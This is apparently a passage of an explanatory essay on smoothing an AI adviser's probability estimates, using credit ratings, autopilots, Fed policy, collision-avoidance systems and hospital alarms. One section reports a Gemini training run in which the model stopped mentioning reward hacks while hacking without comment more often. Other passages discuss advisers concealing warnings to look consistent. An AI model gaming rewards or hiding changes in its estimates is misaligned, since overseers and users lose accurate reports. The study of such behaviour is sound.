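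Cantor and Mann conclude that they found no evidence that investors would benefit if Moody's changed how it manages its ratings. But Moody's was judging its own product, and most of the companies it rated paid for their ratings. The data also ended before the 2008 financial crisis, when slow downgrades did more harm. On the other hand, the one-year test probably favoured the market-based ratings, because Moody's aims to predict risk over longer periods.

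### Independent tests of steady ratings

Independent research is less favourable to the agencies, though it doesn't all agree. In an International Monetary Fund working paper also called *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013) found that through-the-cycle ratings were steadier at first than ratings based on current conditions, but were worse at predicting defaults and prone to sudden large downgrades. The researchers blame smoothing and delay. Basing the ratings on a harsher stress test went about halfway towards solving the problem of sudden downgrades, but analysts could still delay rating changes. In a later paper, Kiff and Kisser call the effect of stable ratings on accuracy an open empirical question.

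*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by investors who subscribe. Moody's ratings were steadier, but they were slower to identify companies at risk of default and ranked companies less accurately. Moody's still lagged after the researchers accounted for its preference for stable ratings. Some of the delay may have had other causes, such as a reluctance to downgrade the companies that pay it, so the gap in accuracy may overstate how much accuracy was lost to steadiness.

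A newer comparison suggests that more frequent rating changes don't guarantee greater accuracy. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that Standard & Poor's, the other dominant agency, was more accurate than Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors and updates its ratings more often. Fitch, which like Standard & Poor's is paid by the companies it rates, was no more accurate than Egan-Jones and sometimes less. Egan-Jones made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, as one would expect given its more frequent updates.

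Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014) found in *The stability and accuracy of credit ratings* that, from 1994 to 2011, Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings were not significantly more accurate in periods when they changed more. The agencies also changed ratings more during bad economic times, mostly by downgrading, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they look past the business cycle. An agency might still lose accuracy by smoothing its ratings further. Recessions may make defaults harder to predict and also force more rating changes, which would hide any accuracy gained from those changes.

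### How small delays become large downgrades

The five-notch filter can delay a downgrade and then make it sudden. Suppose a company starts at A2 and its market-based rating falls one notch a month. After four months it has reached Baa3, the lowest investment grade, but the filtered rating is still A2. In the fifth month the market-based rating falls to Ba1 and the filtered rating drops five notches to match it. Funds that can't hold speculative bonds then have to sell at the same time. If the displayed rating had fallen a notch a month, they would have had several months to reduce their holdings.

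If the company had instead recovered after slipping two notches, the filter would have prevented four rating changes that turned out to be pointless. Smoothing therefore helps when a decline is small and temporary, which is common, and does harm in the rarer case of a long decline. Average stability figures don't show this, because one five-notch drop counts as fewer changes than five one-notch drops.

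The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers is an extreme example. Moody's put Lehman's A2 rating on watch on 10 September 2008. Five days later Lehman announced it was filing for bankruptcy, and Moody's cut the rating ten notches to B3 the same day. The watchlist gave a warning, but too late for many investors to act.

Contracts tied to ratings can make the delay worse. A downgrade below investment grade may raise a company's borrowing costs and force some investors to sell its bonds, which could push a struggling company closer to default. The agency therefore has a reason to wait until it is sure, and by then it may have to cut the rating much further. Steady ratings contribute to this problem, because investors would be less likely to write rules around a rating that changed every week.

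### Which conditions apply to an AI adviser

Steadiness was most useful to these institutions when reversals were costly. The purchasing manager shares this problem to some extent, because cancelling a backup order means paying a fee. Someone who asks a chatbot for an estimate and doesn't act on it has nothing to reverse. The adviser also lacks a rating agency's other reason for caution, because raising its estimate doesn't make the supplier more likely to miss the delivery. That could change if many companies used the same adviser, because a sudden rise in its estimate might send them all to the same backup supplier at once.

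Hurricane forecasters and rating agencies also had noisy inputs. Hurricane models' predictions swing between runs and share prices jump from day to day, much as a language model's answers vary. But the designer of an AI adviser can average several answers from the same morning instead of waiting, as hurricane forecasters average different models. Waiting is easier to justify for errors that remain after averaging.

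Both institutions could also send a warning without changing the steady forecast or rating. Moody's had outlooks and watchlists. The Hurricane Center draws a cone around its predicted path, wide enough to have contained two-thirds of its errors over the past five years, and issues special advisories when a storm changes unexpectedly. The cone only partly substitutes for a current estimate, because the Center sets its width once a year rather than for each storm. An AI adviser that displays a single smoothed number can't give a separate warning unless its designer adds a way to do so.

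Finally, outsiders can check how much accuracy is lost by keeping forecasts and ratings steady. The Center publishes its errors every year alongside those of the models it chose not to follow, and researchers can compare Moody's ratings with market prices and with rival agencies' ratings. The manager could check a smoothed adviser the same way only if the developer kept the unsmoothed estimates and shared them.

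## How smoothing can hide real changes

If the developer shares only the smoothed figures, the manager may see manufactured stability, meaning that the displayed advice is steadier than the underlying estimate. The displayed figure may then cross the manager's threshold late, or the manager may not notice that the adviser has become erratic. The figure may also stay the same for so long that it eventually has to change abruptly.

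### Late warnings

Suppose the displayed figure moves halfway to the current estimate each morning. News raises the estimate from 20% to a new level, where it stays. The table shows when the displayed figure would pass 50%, the level above which a manager would act.

| New estimate | Display on successive mornings | First morning above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 1st |
| 60% | 40%, 50%, 55% | 3rd |
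| 52% | 36%, 44%, 48%, 50%, 51% | 5th |

The delay is longest when the expected gain from acting is smallest. At the prices used earlier, a manager who missed the chance to order during the delay would lose an average of $1,000 if the estimate were 60%, but only $200 if it were 52%. The delay also depends on the user's threshold. Someone who acts only above 80% would wait until the third morning even after the rise to 90%.

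A display that hides every change smaller than five points can stay out of date indefinitely. If it shows 47% and the estimate settles at 51%, the gap never reaches five points, so the manager never gets the recommendation to order. That error does little harm, but smoothing can also hide a large, brief rise. If the estimate goes from 20% to 70% for one day and then returns to 20%, a display that moves halfway to each new estimate peaks at 45% and never reaches the manager's threshold for ordering.

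### Instability as a warning

Smoothing can also hide a fault in the adviser itself. Suppose its web search starts returning articles about the wrong company, and the standard deviation of the random noise in its daily estimate doubles from 5 points to 10. Without smoothing, the typical daily change rises from about 7 points to about 14, which the manager would probably notice. If the display gives each new estimate a weight of 0.2, the typical change rises only from about 1 point to about 2.

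Averaging several answers from the same morning also hides some of this, because an average of 48% could come from answers of 47% and 49% or of 20% and 76%.

It is unclear how useful this warning is. In the hurricane forecasts that Richardson and colleagues studied, jumpier forecasts were no less accurate. But those forecasts came from models that were working normally. When an adviser becomes much more erratic than it used to be, something in the system may have broken, and the study didn't test that case.

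People can also get so used to steadiness that they don't notice when it is a sign of trouble. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a commuter plane that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The captain, possibly already dead from a heart attack, did not answer the first officer's calls. But he rarely answered them anyway, so his silence did not alarm the first officer. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Similarly, a manager whose display hardly ever changes may not notice that something is wrong when it stays the same after a flood.

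### Autopilots that reached their limits

Norman's other cases involve autopilots that corrected for a growing problem without alerting the crew. In February 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the plane level until it could no longer compensate. The plane then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

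The NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, put the main blame on the captain, who was preoccupied with the malfunction and failed to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. According to the University of Bielefeld's account of the inquiry, the captain was watching the falling airspeed and didn't notice that the autopilot was already turning the control wheel as far left as it could. The crew knew that an engine was in trouble, so the autopilot mainly hid how little correction it had left.

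In a case from 1987, fuel was pouring out of one wing of an aircraft while the autopilot compensated for the imbalance. The crew found the problem in time. The flight engineer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling when it shouldn't have been. The captain then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, and when the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Any of the three could have noticed the wheel earlier. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the incident report.

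An autopilot can hide the effects of ice in the same way, because it holds the aircraft steady while the handling gets worse. In January 1997, a Comair flight crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* attributes the crash to ice on the wings and low airspeed with the flaps retracted, which led to a loss of control after the autopilot disconnected automatically. One of the safety issues examined in the NTSB report was the use of autopilots in icing conditions. This accident is less direct evidence of masking than the engine failure, because the low speed and the flaps also contributed.

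Norman argues that poor feedback, not automation itself, is at fault in such cases. A first officer flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have asked why. An autopilot can make corrections without reporting them, so its designers can easily leave the reports out. Norman also warns that adding alarms is a poor solution, since cockpits already have too many unreliable ones.

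In a smoothed adviser, the gap between the displayed probability and the current estimate is like the turned control wheel. It shows how much of the change the designer's rule is hiding, and the manager can't see it. But the autopilots were keeping the aircraft level, whereas smoothing a probability does nothing about the supplier's problems.

The smoothing rule determines whether the displayed figure eventually jumps. A weighted average lags but catches up gradually. A rule that holds the figure until the gap is large enough then closes the whole gap at once, as in late credit rating downgrades. An average can also jump if someone overrides it or restarts it after an update. With either rule, the change may appear when the manager has little time left to respond.

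Central banks face a similar risk. Axios' *Why the Fed might want to jolt the markets* (2022) said that the US Federal Reserve likes to raise interest rates gradually to avoid alarming markets, but might have to move abruptly if its leaders decided it was too far behind. Later that year the Fed raised rates by three-quarters of a point at four meetings in a row, though inflation had also turned out worse than it expected.

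### How informed users read a small change

Users who know that a display is smoothed may read more into each small change. Stein and Sunderam (2018) model this problem for the Fed in *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy*. Suppose the Fed privately decides that its interest rate should be a percentage point higher. It doesn't want to alarm the bond market, so it raises the rate by only a quarter of a point. Investors who understand this habit expect more rises, so long-term rates go up by more than a quarter of a point.

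In the simplest version of the model, the Fed's target for its rate changes by *ε* and the Fed passes on a share *k* of the change. Investors believe that it passes on a share *κ*, so when they see the rate move by *kε*, they infer that the target has moved by *kε*/*κ*. Long-term rates move by that amount. The Fed chooses *k* to minimise

(1 − *k*)²*ε*² + *θ*(*kε*/*κ*)².

The first term is the cost of having the rate away from its target. The second is the cost of upsetting the market, and *θ* is how much the Fed cares about that. The Fed takes investors' beliefs as given, so its best choice is *k* = *κ*²/(*κ*² + *θ*). Investors can work this out, so in equilibrium their belief is correct and *κ* = *k*. Apart from a degenerate case in which the Fed never moves, this gives

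*k*(1 − *k*) = *θ*.

If *θ* is 0.16, the stable solution is *k* = 0.8, which means the Fed passes on 80% of each change. Investors divide the change they see by 0.8 to work out the full change. Long-term rates therefore move just as much as they would without smoothing, but the Fed's own rate is at the wrong level. The Fed would do better to commit to passing on every change in full, but at each meeting it is tempted to pass on a little less than investors expect.

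Smoothing works better if the rate also contains some noise, for example because the Fed moves in round quarter-points. Investors then can't be sure how much of a move reflects the target. The table gives three of Stein and Sunderam's cases, and its last two columns apply their formula for what investors infer.

| Concern about the market (*θ*) | Variance of target changes relative to noise | Share of a change passed on | Market response per point of rate change | Average immediate response to a 100-point change in the target |
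|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 81% | 1.1 points | 87 points |
| 1 | 10 | 29% | 1.6 points | 45 points |
| 1 | 250 | 3% | 5.9 points | 17 points |

In the last case, the Fed barely moves, and the market responds to each small step as if it were almost six times as large. The immediate response is still much smaller than it would be without smoothing, so investors only partly undo the effect of the smoothing. But the rest of the information comes out later and moves the market then. When Stein and Sunderam assumed that the Fed also cared about that later movement, they found that it would do best to act as if it didn't care about the bond market at all.

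Expectations can also make the problem worse. With *θ* at 0.2 and very little noise, the model has two stable outcomes. The Fed passes on 73% of a change in one and 8% in the other. If investors expect tiny steps, even a small one alarms them, so the Fed keeps its steps tiny. An adviser that had trained its users to expect almost no movement could get stuck the same way, because they would see a three-point change as an emergency.

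### Which of the model's assumptions carry over

Some of the assumptions fit AI advice fairly well. The adviser has an estimate that the user can't see, the designer may want to avoid upsetting the user, and random variation in a language model's answers corresponds to the noise.

It is much less realistic to assume that users know how much smoothing to expect. Bond investors study the Fed for a living, but few people who consult an AI adviser would know that its figures were smoothed. The students in the snow-forecast experiments rarely expected a revision to continue, while the participants in Hohle and Teigen's experiments often did, even without a good reason. If users take the displayed figure at face value, smoothing will mislead them as well as keep them calm.

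A designer can also commit to a rule more easily than the Fed can. The Fed decides at every meeting how far to move, while a smoothing rule is software that the designer can publish and leave alone. But the vendor may be tempted to break that commitment if it can change the rule in an update without telling anyone. Publishing the rule also has a drawback, because users can work backward from a simple average to the exact original estimates. A rule that hides small changes is harder to reverse, because many different estimates could produce the same display.

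Whether smoothing works also depends on its purpose. If the Fed cares about the volatility of the short-term rate it sets, and not about the market's expectations, Stein and Sunderam's problem disappears and moving gradually is the right policy. Similarly, smoothing a recommendation to save the manager from repeated cancellation fees works even if the manager knows about it, whereas smoothing a probability to keep the manager from worrying works only if the manager doesn't know.

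*Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets* (Caballero and Simsek, 2022) gives a reason for gradualism that doesn't depend on fooling anyone. In its model, the market sometimes misreads the Fed's beliefs and overreacts to an announcement. Uncertainty about such misunderstandings makes it sensible for the Fed to move more gradually and explain itself more. This is a better argument for smoothing AI advice, because users could easily misread a jump in a probability, but it also supports explaining the jump.

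In Stein and Sunderam's model, if the Fed has even a little private information, it responds to public news as gradually as to private news. When inflation rises, it raises its rate by less than it should, as if it had private reasons for optimism. A smoothed adviser could accidentally give the same impression. If a flood at the supplier's plant is front-page news and the displayed risk rises by only five points, the manager may conclude that the adviser has reassuring information.

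### When looking consistent pays

Advisers may also smooth their advice to protect their own reputations. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, since a fast learner should have strong views. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change the investments when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest the earlier decisions were poor.

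By this logic, a vendor might at first want its adviser to respond dramatically to news, then favor consistency once it had past advice to defend. But if the best advisers also improve fastest, revising advice can be a sign of skill, so customers who understood this wouldn't always reward consistency.

Checking advice against outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that experts who want to look accurate typically don't reveal everything they know, even when their audience later learns what happened.

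For example, suppose suppliers miss 10% of deliveries. Half of all experts read the signs correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, and no expert knows which kind they are. An expert who sees signs of trouble should put the chance of a missed delivery at about 21%, compared with about 5% for one who sees none, so the delivery will probably still arrive. If customers assume that experts report what they see, an expert who reports the signs of trouble can expect customers, on average, to put the chance that they are the better kind at 26%. An expert who hides the signs can expect 54%. The manager loses a warning that the risk has doubled, because giving it would usually make the expert look wrong.

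An AI vendor gains most from looking consistent when customers can see revisions but not errors. This is likely when outcomes come late, or when buyers test a product by asking it the same question twice. The vendor also doesn't pay for backups that the manager orders too late. The incentive is weaker when customers score the advice against outcomes over many deliveries, because smoothing away more than noise then makes the scores worse. Excessive smoothing could also arise unintentionally. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings and users prefer consistent answers, the model may learn to repeat its earlier answers.

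### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

A training accident at Google shows how penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can leave the behaviour itself in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score in training without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

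According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was a small run and not part of any released model.

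The accident did not involve stated confidence, so it is only an analogy for smoothing. But a developer who penalised a model for changing its stated probability could have a similar problem. The model might learn to lower the penalty by making better, less noisy estimates, or by repeating its previous figure whatever the evidence.

Smoothing the display after the model has answered is safer in this respect, because the developer still has the original estimate and can measure how far the displayed one differs from it. If training has taught the model not to report changes in its estimates, the developer may have no record of its actual estimates for comparison.

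### Whether a smoothed probability is dishonest

On day 4 of the earlier example, the adviser's estimate was 60%, but the smoothed display showed 48%. It would be false to present 48% as the adviser's current best estimate. Even if the vendor accurately labels it "weighted average of recent estimates", a manager who reads it may wait when the current estimate favours ordering.

Developers' published rules for their models suggest that a true label isn't always enough. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that by default a model should not mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. An estimate on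 the other side of the manager's threshold seems to be that kind of information.

These rules apply to the model's output. A model could truthfully report 60% to a purchasing program written by another company, and the program could then display 48%. The manager would be just as misinformed, even though the model had followed the rules.

A smoothed display can also be calibrated and still hide new information. Suppose the adviser makes good estimates of the chance that a supplier will miss a delivery, but the display always shows yesterday's estimate. Over many deliveries, the supplier will miss about 70% of those for which the display showed 70%, so the display is calibrated even though it leaves out everything the adviser learned today.

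One defense of smoothing is that all advice simplifies. A doctor who says a treatment will "probably" work leaves out a great deal, and an adviser that rounds 59.7% to 60% doesn't show its exact estimate, but few people would call either deceptive. Some smoothing is no worse, and averaging four answers from the same morning brings the figure closer to what the adviser's evidence supports.

Unlike rounding, heavy smoothing produces errors that are largest just after important news and always lean towards the old figure. The developer can therefore predict which way the display will move next, so it is misleading to present today's figure as the best estimate available. Labelling the figure as an average corrects this, but whether the label is enough depends on whether the manager would act differently if shown the current estimate. On day 2 of the example, the estimate was 45% and the display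 showed 37.5%, and the manager would have waited either way.

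## Ways to steady a recommendation and still show the estimate

A designer can steady only the recommendation and report the probability as estimated. The manager then sees the current estimate every morning, but the advice to order or cancel changes less often. Steadier advice can also save money, because orders are costly to undo.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Costs are in hundreds of dollars. As before, a missed delivery costs 100 and a backup costs 50. The backup firm keeps 20 if the manager cancels. We assume that a backup fully prevents the loss.

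Before ordering, the manager compares a certain cost of 50 with an expected loss of 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of a missed delivery. Ordering is cheaper if *p* is above 50%. Once the manager has ordered, keeping the backup costs 50 in total, while cancelling costs 20 plus the expected loss. Cancelling is therefore cheaper only if

20 + 100*p* < 50,

which means that *p* is below 30%. Between 30% and 50%, the manager should keep an existing order but not place a new one. This is an example of hysteresis, which means using one threshold to start an action and a lower one to stop it. Many thermostats work this way, so that a boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds.

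| Day | Estimate shown | Advice with one threshold (50%) | Advice with two thresholds (50% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | Order | Order |
| 2 | 45% | Cancel | Keep the order |
| 3 | 52% | Order again | Keep the order |
| 4 | 40% | Cancel again | Keep the order |

With one threshold, the manager pays two cancellation fees and ends up without a backup, for an expected cost of 40 + 40 = 80. With two thresholds, the manager pays 50, and the display still shows the current estimate every day. If the display had instead smoothed the probability by moving halfway to each new estimate, it would have shown 45.5% on day 4, and the one-threshold rule would still have recommended cancelling.

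The gap between the thresholds equals the cancellation fee. If the manager could cancel for free, both thresholds would be 50%, and the recommendation should change whenever the estimate crosses 50%. If the backup firm refunded nothing, the manager should never cancel. Widening the gap beyond the real fee makes the recommendation steadier but leads to worse decisions.

The right advice also depends on whether the manager has already placed an order, so the adviser needs to know this. At 40%, a manager who ordered on day 1 should keep the order, and one who didn't should wait.

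Two thresholds can also prolong a mistake caused by noise. If the right estimate is 48% and a noisy answer of 53% triggers an order, the manager will keep that order unless a later estimate falls below 30%. The mistake costs only 2 on average, since a backup costs 50 and the expected loss without one is 48. Averaging several answers before applying the thresholds would make such mistakes rarer.

### The value of waiting

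These thresholds assume the manager will learn nothing more after each day's decision. Suppose instead that today's estimate is 45%, and tomorrow's news will move it to either 5% or 85% with equal probability. Suppose also that the manager orders today. If the estimate rises, the cost is 50. If it falls, the manager cancels, and the expected cost is 20 + 5 = 25. The average is 37.5.

If the backup will cost the same tomorrow, waiting is better. The manager then orders only if the estimate rises, for an average cost of (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. If the price and delivery time never changed, the manager would have no reason to order before the last possible day. But if the backup firm is about to sell out, not ordering today has an expected cost of 45. The manager should then order, even though the estimate is below 50%.

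The designer can find the right thresholds for each day by working backwards from the delivery date, calculating the best choice on each day given the best choices on later days. Engineers used the same method to decide when an aircraft's warning system should change its instructions to pilots.

### Reversed instructions in the cockpit

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. It sometimes has to reverse an instruction to prevent a fatal collision, even though the reversal can confuse pilots. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller and descended.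 Reversing the second crew's instruction would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules didn't allow it.

Engineers later changed the rules. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes a proposal that made reversals easier when one aircraft was moving against its instruction, and forbade reversals that would probably make the aircraft cross each other's altitude twice.

The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, puts a price on reversals. Its designers assigned a large cost to a near-collision and smaller costs to alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent. Kochenderfer (2011) gives the calculation for choosing between actions. If *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from situation *s* with *k* steps left, then

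*J*ₖ(*s*) = the minimum over actions *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)].

Here *C* is the immediate cost of the action, *T* is the probability that it leads to situation *s*′, and the sum covers every next situation. The situation has to include the instruction already in force so that the calculation can include a cost for reversing it. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the aircraft's positions every second and looks up the action with the lowest cost.

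Sometimes that action is to wait. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, ACAS X may delay its alert for a moment to see which ends up higher, because an early instruction might need reversing.

The developers of ACAS X had to tune the penalty for reversing an instruction. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. After nine versions and fifteen months, ACAS X made about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

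ACAS X was also safer than TCAS. Its risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. But the penalty on reversals may still have made ACAS X less safe than it would otherwise have been. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, including the one with too many reversals, and Holland and colleagues don't report how the risk ratio changed as they raised the penalty.

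Later tests found smaller gains. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X produced 46% fewer reversals than TCAS (556 versus 1,029) in simulations based on 293,101 recorded encounters. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested a later version of ACAS X on European traffic.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
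| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have a system but one pilot ignores it | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio when both have a system, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction to change course | 97% | 85% |

ACAS X was therefore safer overall but slightly less safe in one altitude band. EUROCONTROL traced this to an instruction to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, so the penalty on reversals was probably not the cause. Aviation experts accepted the missing alerts because the system gave fewer alerts and lowered the collision risk overall.

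In EUROCONTROL's simulated traffic, ACAS X made 82% fewer reversals than TCAS when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, but 36.5% more when the other aircraft had none. An aircraft without a system can't coordinate its moves, so new information may more often justify a reversal. EUROCONTROL considers extra reversals acceptable if safety also improves. A supplier adviser should likewise be free to reverse its recommendation after a flood if the expected saving exceeds the fee.

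### Delayed alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as blood oxygen crosses a threshold. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, cite studies in which 85–99% of alarms needed no immediate treatment. Nurses who hear too many of these may respond slowly to a real emergency. Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by setting the monitor to sound only if the reading stays beyond the threshold for a certain time.

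Lansdowne and colleagues simulated different alarm settings on 44,900 hours of oxygen readings from 962 intensive care records. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut the alarm rate by 62%. The share of alarms in which oxygen recovered within a minute fell from 70.7% to 26.7%. These figures imply that alarms for brief dips fell by about 86% and alarms for longer ones by only about 5%, although the lower threshold also changes what counts as a dip.

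The remaining alarms would have sounded at least ten seconds later. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that looser settings could slow the response to a real event. Their simulation used old records, so they could not tell whether the delay would have harmed any patients or whether nurses would have responded faster with fewer alarms.

Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, observed alarms on a working ward. According to the commentary *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, 34% of the alarms stopped by themselves with no staff in the room. A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. The delay figures were calculated from how long each alarm lasted.

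The benefit of a delay depends on the signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay could remove up to 55% of alarms for a slow heartbeat and 42% of those for low oxygen, but only 11% of those for low blood pressure. An AI adviser might also need different rules for different questions.

Oxygen monitors take readings every second, so a short delay is enough to filter out a brief error. An adviser that makes one estimate each morning would have to wait a whole day for a second estimate, so averaging several answers from the same morning is a better filter.

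### What to show the manager

On day 4 of the ordering example, the screen could read: "40% chance of a missed delivery. Keep the backup, because cancelling saves money only below 30%." Without the explanation, a manager who remembers the 50% rule might think the advice was a mistake. TCAS already gives pilots a display of this kind, showing the positions of nearby aircraft alongside its instruction. Credit rating outlooks also put a more current signal next to a steady rating.

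The designer could also show a range, give a reason for each change, or show large changes without smoothing. The experiments below tested parts of these ideas on users but did not compare the complete displays.

| Display | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live estimate beside a steady recommendation | McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continually updated confidence figure | Fewer stalls, and pilots more often reversed a response that wasn't working |
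| A range | Burgeno and Joslyn added a calibrated probability to changing snow forecasts | Higher trust and better decisions, but no test of a range |
| A reason for each change | Srinivasan and Thomason added explanations when users' trust was low | Fewer rejections of correct advice, but no test of changed advice |
| An override for large changes | Simulations and recorded data only | No result for users |

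A range such as "48%, with answers between 44% and 53%" would show the manager how much the adviser's answers vary. But it would leave out any error that all the answers share, so it should be labeled as covering only repeated answers to the same question.

The reason given for a change can also mislead. If the estimate rises from 44% to 53% through random sampling, a language model asked to explain the rise may produce a plausible story about port delays. The software can check a reason before displaying it by running the question again without the relevant article. If the average estimate is 56% with the strike report and 31% without it, the report probably explains the rise. If the averages are nearly equal, the display should say that no new evidence explains the change.

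An override matters most when the designer smooths the probability or when the manager doesn't look at the screen every day. *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* (Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for hospital alarms in which the delay depends on how far the reading has crossed the threshold, so the alarm can sound sooner for a dangerously low reading than for a borderline one.

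To set an override for the adviser, the designer needs to know how large a jump noise can produce. If single answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two mornings' answers has a standard deviation of about 7. If the errors are normally distributed, noise alone will cause a jump of at least 20 points about once in 200 mornings. If the adviser averages four answers each morning, a 10-point jump is equally rare, so the override can respond to changes half as large without more false alarms.

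The override should compare today's estimate with the figure shown when the manager last made a decision. If it measured only the change since yesterday, a rise of 6 points a day for a week would never trigger it.

### Testing a rule before using it

To test any rule, the developer needs a log of the unsmoothed estimates. The log should also include the individual answers, the articles the model read, the model version, the displayed figure and recommendation, what the manager did, and whether the delivery arrived. The developer can then apply several rules to the same past deliveries and compare the results.

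The developer should measure how long each rule takes to respond to real changes. The list of real changes should come from sources outside the adviser, such as dated records of strikes, floods and factory closures. If the developer counts a change as real only when the estimate stays high for three days, the test will favour rules that wait three days. The results should include the longest delays as well as the average, because one late warning about a flood may do more harm than many slightly late warnings about traffic.

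The developer should also count false reversals, in which the recommendation changes and then changes back with no news in between. The developer can compare the two measures by putting a price on each. Suppose that over a year a rule prevents ten needless cancellations, saving 200, but delays three warnings when the estimate is 80%. If each delay means losing the chance to order, each costs 80 − 50 = 30. The three delays then cost 90, so the rule is worth using. It would not be worth using with seven such delays, which would cost 210.

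Rare events are hard to test because a year's log may contain no floods. EUROCONTROL dealt with this by testing ACAS X on both recorded radar tracks and simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. When the results disagreed, it generally trusted the recorded data more, since simulations can introduce distortions. It also ran both systems on the same encounters, which makes a difference between them easier to detect because each encounter's difficulty affects both. A developer could similarly add invented floods and strikes to the supplier log, but should report those results separately.

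Setting the pass criteria before seeing the results also helps. Holland and colleagues required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. EUROCONTROL used criteria from 2015, and ACAS X fell at least partly outside the limits on two of the ten most important. The developers and regulators then had to justify those failures openly.

The developer needs an experiment to learn how people will react to the new display, because a replay of old data can't show that. The experiment should randomly assign managers to see the live estimate alone, a smoothed estimate, or the live estimate with a steady recommendation. All the managers should face the same cases, including some in which the adviser is wrong and checking would reveal the error. The experiment should mainly measure the cost of the managers' decisions, how quickly they respond to news, and how many of the adviser's errors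 they catch.

Choosing a display by trust ratings alone could lead to the wrong choice. In the grid-game experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people were about equally satisfied with two kinds of demonstration, although one led to far better choices. Managers might similarly rate a steady display highly because it hides the changes that would have prompted them to check.

If managers catch 40% of errors with one display and 60% with another, such an experiment needs about 95 managers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each manager faces one error. It should also last long enough for their checking habits to settle.

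Hospitals can run similar checks after a change. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a team that changed alarm limits and delays on its ward. The team recorded both the number of alarms and how long babies' oxygen levels stayed in the target range. If it had counted only alarms, any longer delay would have looked like an improvement.

### What European law requires

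The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Four of its articles affect how a developer could use smoothing, though the Act has no specific rule on it.

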